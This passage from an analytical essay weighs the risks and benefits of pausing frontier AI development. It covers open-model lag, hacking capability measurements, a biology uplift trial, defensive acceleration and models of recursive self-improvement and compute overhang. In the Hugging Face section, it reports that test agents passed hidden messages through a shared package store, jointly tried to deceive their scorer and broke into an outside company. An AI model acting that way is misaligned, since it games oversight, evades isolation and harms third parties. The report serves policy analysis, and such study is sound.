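The third row includes only nuclear weapons and pathogens as other risks. The superforecasters put the total risk of extinction at 1 percent, so they may have had further dangers in mind. If all risks other than AI were included, the cut in AI risk needed would be about 2 percent. On all of these estimates, a delay that made AI even 5 percent less dangerous would reduce the total risk. It is harder to tell whether a delay would make AI safer at all. If it let a less careful developer take the lead, it could make AI more dangerous,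 and the total risk would then rise whatever the nuclear and biological risks were.

The risk from waiting may also be lower than 0.1 percentage points. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics together make up only about 0.3 points of Ord's total for the century. Most of the rest of his non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics and from technologies not yet developed or foreseen. Advanced AI might protect people from these, but it might also bring them sooner. If governments adopted the nuclear policies that experts favour, less danger would remain for AI to remove.

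Someone who cares mainly about deaths has to convert these risks into expected deaths before comparing them, because a nuclear war that kills 10 million people isn't equivalent to extinction. The nuclear experts put the risk of such a war at 0.25 percent a year. If, pessimistically, every such war killed 5 billion people, and AI would halve the risk, a two-year delay would add 0.25 percentage points of risk, or 12.5 million expected deaths. If the delay also cut a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, it would prevent about 80 million expected deaths. If the AI risk were 1 percent, it would prevent only 8 million, fewer than it would add.

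Some evidence supports the case in which AI makes other dangers worse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed harm from AI over the next five years. They gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in 18 of 24 areas, and their estimates for weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10 percent even with practical safeguards. But the threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large, so these figures can't be used to calculate the risk of extinction.

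AI might also help attackers first and defenders later. Suppose it raised other risks by half for five years and then cut them to half of today's level. A two-year delay would postpone the dangerous period without shortening it, and would still add 0.1 points of risk because the safer period would start two years later. The five dangerous years would add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 points of risk above today's rate. If governments used the delay to screen orders for synthetic DNA and install better air filters, and these measures removed 40 percent of that added risk, they would offset the full 0.1 points, before counting any improvement in the safety of AI itself.

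## Risks from AI that already exists, and the case for defence over delay

If every developer stopped training new models, people would still use the existing ones, and some of those would become more dangerous. A developer can get more out of a finished model by building better software around it or letting it work for longer.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that Claude Opus 5 scored higher with better software on a test of how well AI can improve a small open model. It scored 34.1 percent by itself and 44.7 percent inside Locus, a research system from the company Intology. With Locus, it also scored higher than Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which scored 41.8 percent.

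More computing time can make an even bigger difference. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average, and 15.6 with more computing time. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when researchers let it retry its failures with a much larger computing budget. New models since 2024 have doubled the length every 5.7 months, so an equal gain from new models would take about ten months. Part of the gain may come from the second try, and larger budgets cost money. Still, the danger from hacking might grow during a training pause of a few months.

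### How quickly open models follow

A pause would also leave open-weight models in circulation. Anyone can download and modify these models, including by removing their safeguards, and nobody can recall them. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or a partner controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many tests of general ability. In July AISI published an estimate of the lag in hacking alone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an earlier estimate of the lag in general ability and a later one for hacking.

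| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which covered four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the second, a simulated network attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders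 responding to the attack, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The true lag may be longer than Epoch's four months. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that it is almost twice what public tests show. The lag may also have stopped shrinking. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. That summer AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it well below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

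AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities. How much a pause would change this time depends on who takes part. Suppose the lag is six months. If all developers paused for a year, today's most advanced hacking abilities would reach the public after about 18 months instead of six. If only the closed developers paused, those abilities would still arrive in about six months, although nothing more advanced would be following them.

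### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known accident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face, involved models that OpenAI was testing, and the main one had not been released. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

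OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them eventually used it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they began joint projects to deceive it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

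The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts. The investigators' account has gaps. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover, and excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. The investigators also had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse most of it.

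A training pause announced that week would have left these models intact and allowed OpenAI to keep testing them. A delayed release would not have helped either. Properly isolating the agents might have prevented the attack. An earlier pause might have too, since GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, and most of the rest came from a newer internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it may be the last.

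Hugging Face's defenders used AI too. An automated system detected the break-in, and AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The closed models the defenders tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so the defenders used GLM-5.2 instead. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took this as proof that limits on American models weaken defence. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards. Giving identified security teams fuller access to closed models would deal with the problem without removing safeguards for everyone else.

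### Novices in a laboratory

The evidence is weaker for biological weapons, where the fear is that chatbots could give many more people the skills to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that fear in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards off.

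The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce this difference. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

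Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, its results make a very large benefit to novices from those models unlikely. The trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who are better at noticing a wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate.

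The models also date from mid-2025. The trial suggests that if the world had paused then, novices would have gained little from the AI left in use. Novices might gain more if the pause came now, because later models are stronger and people have become better at using them. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much biological risk a pause now would leave.

### Work and power

Employers have not yet used existing AI for everything it can do, so they could keep replacing workers during a pause. A pause would limit how many jobs AI could eventually take over, but it might speed up replacement by existing models, because these would probably become cheaper if developers could use their chips only to serve customers.

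How much this matters depends on how fast employers adopt AI. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades, which would give workers and schools time to adjust without a slowdown. If it took five years instead, a pause in training new models would help people who lost their jobs less than unemployment insurance, retraining or a share of the profits from AI would.

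Existing AI can also help concentrate power. A government that wanted to read everyone's messages once needed many officials, some of whom might have refused or leaked. AI can now do much of that reading. Companies that own the best models and most of the chips may gain power over the customers and governments that depend on them. Open models spread that power more widely, but they give criminals the same access as everyone else. A pause could protect the leading companies' position if it stopped newcomers from catching up, and it would also give power to whoever enforced it.

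### Choosing which technologies come first

Since a pause leaves all these dangers in place, some people would rather work on defences. One source of this view is the principle of differential technological development, which Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper on existential risks. The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. For example, a vaccine platform can save millions of people if it is ready before an engineered virus appears, but may be too late otherwise. Bostrom therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. The second recommendation could justify slowing frontier AI, so the principle isn't purely an alternative to delay.

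Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as cleaner indoor air, early disease detection, secure software and tools for checking disputed claims. He prefers these partly because they need no central authority to decide what everyone else may build. But in a January 2025 follow-up, he also considered having governments prepare an emergency measure that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, to give people more time to get ready.

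In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most developed case against restricting AI. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, whose effects depended on how quickly people and organisations could adopt them. They want policy to concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that keeping AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would control AI with familiar engineering methods, including audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and giving each program only the access it needs. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

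The Hugging Face attack partly supports them. Limiting each agent's access is a standard precaution, and OpenAI's agents got around it through a package store that was never designed to keep users apart. But the attack also shows how hard it is, even for a leading AI company, to apply such a precaution completely.

A lot of new evidence bearing on their thesis has appeared since 2025. In September of that year, in a guide on their website AI as Normal Technology, they warned people against adopting the thesis just because GPT-5 had disappointed them, since a single release is little evidence of where AI is heading. The same caution applies to a single impressive release. The jumps in hacking ability in 2026 are harder to dismiss, because they came from several developers and AISI measured them. They don't contradict the claim that economic change will be slow, but they make it riskier to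 assume that dangerous uses will spread just as slowly.

A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, replies to a writer who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but would still restrict which models companies can release. Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections to such measures: they restrict activity before any harm occurs, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government processes. These are reasons to demand strong evidence before stopping anyone, but they have less force where the first serious harm could be irreversible. The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which is a problem for a policy that depends on it.

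### Whether defences can arrive in time

People who favour a slowdown can accept nearly all of this and reply that defences take time to install. In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used for its defence, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each, after the fixes became public but before users received them. Publishing a fix therefore put users at risk until it reached them. Some organisations respond much more slowly than a browser company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

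A calculation with invented numbers shows how pace and defence interact. Suppose each new generation of AI makes one new kind of attack possible, and open models make it available to everyone five months later. A hospital that needs 12 months from the first warning to protect itself is then exposed to each new attack for seven months. The table gives the share of time the hospital is exposed to at least one such attack.

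| Time between generations | Protection takes 12 months | Protection takes 8 months | Protection takes 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | All the time | 50% | Never |
| 12 months | 58% | 25% | Never |
| 24 months | 29% | 13% | Never |

Halving the pace of AI and speeding up protection both reduce exposure, and doing both reduces it more than either alone. Fast enough protection brings exposure to zero at any pace of AI, which slowing down alone never does. Real defences may do better than this, since some, such as safer programming languages, block many attacks at once, but they may also do worse, because attackers can sometimes misuse closed models without waiting for an open one.

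The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, combines the two approaches. Under its proposal, the government would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to new uses of AI, safety work or society's defences. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents the same proposal but expresses uncertainty about whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms, especially if governments regulate badly. New uses of existing AI could also speed up job losses, so putting money and chips into defences would reduce harm more reliably than putting them into new products.

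All of these defences assume that people can foresee roughly how an attack will come, or recover if they don't. An AI far more capable than people might find ways to attack that nobody had thought of, and if it took control, people could not recover. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "superintelligence" confuses ability with power, and that what a system can do depends on the access people give it. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack obtained access that nobody had given them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though that doesn't show it is wrong.

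Defenders would also have powerful AI, which might find weaknesses before an attacker did. But to rely on it against a system that people could not match on their own, defenders would have to know that it was working for them, and air filtration and secure software cannot establish that.

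## Whether the present rate can last, and whether a pause would be made up afterwards

The faster AI improves, the less time defenders have between one generation and the next. A pause gives them more time only if developers don't make up the lost progress soon afterwards. Both the pace of progress and whether developers catch up after a pause depend on how quickly computing power, money and research effort grow, and on how much of the research AI can do by itself.

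### How fast AI is improving

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes the best score on its index of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has followed a faster trend since early 2024. In September 2026 Epoch put the rise at about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier, which is close to that trend.

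Growing inputs are enough to explain a rise of about this size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate how the index responds to training compute, and its figure implies that each doubling adds about 4.5 points. The paper cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add about 10 points a year. Researchers also keep finding methods that get the same result from less compute. One estimate is that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, which is equivalent to tripling compute and would add another 7 points. The total of 17 is slightly more than the observed rise. The match is rough because these estimates rest on older data, but the rise can be explained without a sudden acceleration.

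METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that this horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. It grew eight- to tenfold each year, doubling about every four months, which is a steady pace in percentage terms.

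Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. METR's later values can't show whether the trend has changed, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a model that kept to the old trend would have passed 16 hours within two months of Opus 4.6. To measure a horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to fail. Clark mentions that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought AI might handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026, but the current tests could not confirm this.

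This gap covers the months since the summer of 2026, and Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster during those months. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which gives his claim some support. But the comparison seems to be with a company whose researchers have no AI, not with Anthropic a year earlier. Progress could still be on its old trend, with AI contributing half of it, if, for example, new ideas are getting harder to find.

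Todd looked for other signs of an acceleration after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and found them mixed. Revenue from frontier AI seemed to be growing faster, but mainly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. The price of compute might have been rising, as it would if better methods were making each chip more useful. AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but Todd thought this probably wasn't enough to speed up progress much.

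### When AI research feeds on itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possible future in which AI does all the work of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. Each system would build a better one, which would do the next round of research faster. Progress would keep accelerating only if these gains were large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research as the easier discoveries are used up.

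Cunningham and eight other economists, including Philip Trammell, work out how strong the feedback loop between AI and AI research would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because steady improvement may require ever more research effort, as it has in older industries from farming to semiconductors.

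Suppose researchers make their methods 1 percent more efficient, so that the same compute goes 1 percent further. On the economists' figures, this adds 0.065 points to the index, and the slightly better AI then adds to research effort. If each point raises research effort by about 15 percent, 0.065 points raise it by 1 percent. The economists assume that 1 percent more effort eventually makes methods 1 percent more efficient, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The first improvement then leads to a second of the same size, and the process continues. If a point adds less than 15 percent, each improvement is smaller than the one before and the effect dies out.

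To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when the older model came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent needed to set off an explosion. At that rate, a 1 percent improvement in methods leads to a further 0.6 percent or so, then to smaller gains, for a total of between 2 and 2.5 percent, so AI would more than double the benefit of each discovery.

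Nine percent is probably too high. The economists think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and research depends on more than staff. If salaries are about a third of research costs, as one estimate they cite suggests, quadrupling staff output raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent a point. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the rate over those points would be 19 percent a point, enough to pass the threshold.

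The threshold is also uncertain. The table applies the economists' formula to other estimates they cite and, in the last row, to an invented figure for research effort.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 3-fold | 15% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
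| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

If methods improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent a point would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. If research effort has grown faster than people think, the loop is further from that point. The last row matters because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders don't know how much of its research spending this represents.

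*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the same problem somewhat like an epidemic. It derives a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be fast while the number stays below 1, if researchers are very productive. Neither a steady index nor a sudden jump in it would therefore prove whether the feedback is weak or strong.

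### What companies report about their own research

AI companies have published a lot about their own use of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to working with agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from it. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared research decisions made by people and by AI, Mythos Preview's were better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

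The second figure is closer to what the loop requires, because choosing what to try next has been one of AI's weaker points. The number of lines of code written is a poor measure of discoveries. If methods had also started to improve eight times as fast, they alone would have added more than 50 points a year to Epoch's index, which has not risen nearly that fast.

OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents for its median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 600 dollars in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise, from late July, began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but not how much faster researchers make discoveries with them.

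METR ran a test that comes closer to measuring discoveries. Volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and their 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes people about 16 hours, including work on ideas that fail, and costs roughly 2,500 dollars. It then gave six AI models up to 10,000 dollars each to improve an already fast version. At METR's estimated rate, which it stresses is very uncertain, people would gain about 4 percent for that money. The AI models made only small contributions.

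*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly takes the fruit it can reach, which may look like the start of an acceleration, and then slows down because the rest hangs too high. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For instance, if a program uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, AI can at most double the program's speed. AI may also improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, while progress stays slow on work that is harder to check.

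The time each round takes also limits how explosive the loop can be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth, in which capability would shoot up without limit by a particular date, is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, because those models leave out the time needed to go round the loop. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Twelve large improvements could still change the world, so even finite growth might be too fast for regulators or safety researchers to follow.

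The economists don't rule out a rapid acceleration either. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them write that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of the possible bottlenecks. They think the most uncertain link in the loop is the effect of better AI on the speed of research. Forecasts have differed widely. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

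### Chips, power and money

The present pace depends on inputs that triple or quadruple every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A data centre needs processors, memory chips and electricity at the same time, so a shortage of any one of them holds up the rest. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

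Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that AI has grown so fast partly because huge amounts of text were already digital and most office work had already moved onto computers, where AI could take it over. Some of these advantages will run out. Estimates of past growth also differ. The article says that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, whereas growth of 3.3-fold a year would give less than 400-fold even over five full years.

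AI companies may run out of money before they run out of ideas. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investment still funds most of their spending. If the whole industry spent 1 trillion dollars in one year and then tripled its spending annually, it would be spending 81 trillion four years later, most of what the world now produces in a year. Compute could grow faster than spending if chips got cheaper, but they might not. Clark describes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute could become ten or more times as expensive because AI systems will find so many profitable uses for it.

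Such a shortage would affect AI researchers too. In 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other work. AI can propose new experiments much faster than people can build data centres to run them. Running the AI also costs money. OpenAI's median researcher spent 600 dollars a day on agents, which would pay for four hours of human work at the 150 dollars an hour METR assumed. A company gains from that spending only if the agents save more than four hours of work a day or do work that people couldn't.

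If training compute only doubled each year, rather than growing four- to fivefold, it would add 4.5 points a year to Epoch's index instead of about 10. Progress would slow noticeably, but with better methods adding another 7 points, the index would still rise by 11 or 12 points a year.

The 7 points may themselves depend on more compute, however. Some of the best methods work only, or mainly, on very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals

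min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. While A is smaller than T, better methods raise capability. Once A is larger than T, further discoveries do nothing until someone trains a bigger model. In that case a limit on compute would eventually stop progress, even if AI had automated all of the research.

The same example shows how progress could be faster after a halt in compute growth. If compute stops growing while methods continue to improve, A moves ahead of T. When training compute grows again, each doubling quadruples capability, instead of doubling it as usual, until compute has caught up with the methods.

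Scarce inputs therefore seem likely to slow progress within some years, unless AI's own contribution grows enough to compensate. The evidence so far fits a steady pace better than an explosion, but it is weakest for the second half of 2026, the period people most disagree about.

### Two claims about overhang

Compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up without being used for training, for example during a pause, and could later speed up progress suddenly. Some people used to cite avoiding an overhang as a reason to build AI as quickly as possible. They argued that if the best AI always needed a large share of the world's computers, no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of powerful systems, and society would have time to adapt.

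In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason for moving fast, according to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The page points out that he then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which undermines the argument. It also gives reasons to doubt that hurrying would keep change gradual. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computers might soon find methods that let the same computers run a thousand better ones. A human brain uses far less electricity than a data centre, so AI has a lot of room to become more efficient. And if training takes so much compute, finishing it frees many chips to run copies of the model.

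*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post written in August 2023, distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm, because of the rush that follows it, from the weaker claim that a pause gains less time than it appears to. People often confuse the two. A two-year pause that delayed dangerous AI by one year would be less useful than its supporters hoped, but it would still gain a year.

The claim of net harm also assumes that researchers would learn most of what they need about safety from models close to the dangerous level, and that the rush after a pause would leave them less time with those models than they would have had without one. The post imagines two worlds in which capability rises from 0 to 10. In one, it rises by one point each year. In the other, it stays at 0 for nine years and then jumps to 10, so researchers never get to study a model at 7 or 8, which might have taught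 them how to handle one at 10.

A jump like that is unlikely, according to the post. Companies that couldn't train new models would have less reason to buy chips, improve their tools and hire researchers, and manufacturers would build fewer factories. Much of the work also has to happen in a fixed order, because a new method often builds on experiments with the previous one. The post cites the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence that a pause would not remove every bottleneck at once.

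How far these inputs would shrink depends on how long the pause lasts and whether it has a known end date. During a short pause with a known end date, companies would have good reason to finish data centres already under construction and to prepare training data for when it ended. Investors might put their money elsewhere if the pause were long and had no end date. In both cases, strong customer demand would keep chip production growing, since running existing models also requires chips. A pause on training alone would probably leave a larger overhang today than in 2023, because many more people now pay to use AI.

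There are few close historical parallels. In the 1970s biologists suspended some early experiments with recombinant DNA, then resumed them under safety guidelines. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, and lifting the ban did not quickly lead to many vaccines. But AI companies' compute might quadruple every year, and the tools for making vaccines were not improving that fast, so these cases are weak evidence of how fast AI would catch up.

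### How much of a pause would be made up

In Gan's model of a laboratory, compute quadruples every year and research speed grows with the square root of compute. A laboratory that pauses for a year at the start can therefore do research twice as fast as it could have without waiting, and it reaches the final milestone only 5.2 months late. The other rows of the table show results from the same model with compute growing more slowly during the pause, as predicted in the 2023 post.

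| Growth of compute during a 12-month pause | Research speed on resuming | Delay of the final milestone | Share of the pause made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 12 months | None |
| Doubles | 1.4 times | 8.4 months | 30% |
| Quadruples | 2 times | 5.2 months | 56% |

The weaker claim about overhang holds unless compute stops growing. In the case with the fastest growth, the laboratory makes up more than half of the pause, but it doesn't catch up completely in any of these cases. To do that, it would need another source of speed, such as methods discovered during the pause that nobody was allowed to use.

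The model also provides a way to test the claim of net harm. Without a pause, the laboratory spends 15.1 months on the lower half of the capability range and 2.9 months on the upper half. With a year's pause at the start and quadrupling compute, it spends 21.2 months on the lower half, including the pause, and 2.1 months on the upper half. Safety researchers gain about six months with weaker models and lose about three and a half weeks with stronger ones. For them to learn less overall, they would have to learn seven or eight times as much from a month with the stronger models as from a month with the weaker ones. This could be true if most important problems first appear near the end, but it is a much stronger assumption than that better models teach more.

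### Early and late pauses

To isolate the effect of rushing after the same pause, Gan asks what happens to risk if safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory stops capability research for 12 months while its compute keeps growing. It then returns half of its compute to capability research, as before, and uses the larger supply to advance capabilities as fast as it can.

At the first model's low hazard of 0.00235 a month, a 12-month pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Afterwards the laboratory moves through each level of capability faster, taking half the usual time at first and about three quarters of it at the end. It therefore spends less time with the later, more dangerous models, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201. Even though nobody learns anything during the pause, the net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent.

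In the model, a rush after the restart can reduce risk because it shortens the most dangerous period. Faster growth can be safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work for the same reason. The model also stops counting danger at the final milestone, so reaching it sooner counts as escaping the danger.

Starting the pause later only modestly changes how much risk it avoids, but it keeps a much more dangerous model in place while the laboratory waits. If the pause starts in month 12.8, the risk it avoids equals the risk added by waiting. A month of waiting is by then about nine and a half times as dangerous as at the start. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause that starts any later raises the total risk.

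Like the 7.7 percent limit on capability research, other ways of slowing down raise the risk in the same circumstances. Requiring researchers to use 21-month-old AI models raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because it slows the laboratory most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. These delays could still be worthwhile if safety research works well enough.

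The benefit of an early pause depends on how transition risk responds to speed. Gan assumes that the monthly hazard from training stronger models is proportional to the speed of progress, so rushing to catch up after a pause leaves total transition risk unchanged. This corresponds to ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If hurried developers skip tests or have no time to learn from one model before training the next, ζ is above 1 and the rush adds risk.

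Suppose ζ is 2, so that total transition risk at each level is proportional to speed. After the pause, the laboratory moves through every level at least 1.35 times as fast as it would have without the pause. At full speed, transition risk contributes 0.69, half of the cumulative hazard, so the faster pace adds at least 0.35 × 0.69 = 0.24. That is more than the 0.173 the pause had saved, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 77 percent or more. The true value of ζ is unknown, but in this scenario the early pause stops helping when ζ reaches roughly 1.65.

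A limit on the speed of the restart would prevent the rush. If the laboratory had to resume its original path after the pause, one year late, transition risk would not rise for any value of ζ. The laboratory would give up the quick passage through the dangerous levels, so a pause in which nobody learned anything would add only its 0.028 of extra hazard, or about 0.7 percentage points of risk. Even slightly productive safety research would outweigh that increase. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another paper by Gan, considers how growing compute would affect an international pause, where more than one party would have to accept such a limit.

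## Whether one company or country can slow down alone

A company that pauses alone may make up part of the lost time later, but its rivals keep working while it pauses. According to The AI Daily Brief, some critics of the summer's open letter complained that the industry could in theory stop the work itself instead of asking the government for help. The usual answer is that the first developer to slow down could lose, even though every developer might prefer a slower race.

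### A race between two developers

In an example with invented numbers, two equally good developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both go slowly, and each developer that goes fast adds 10 percentage points. If they go at the same speed, they are equally likely to win, but a fast developer beats a slow one 80 percent of the time. A developer's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times its chance of winning times 100.

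| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
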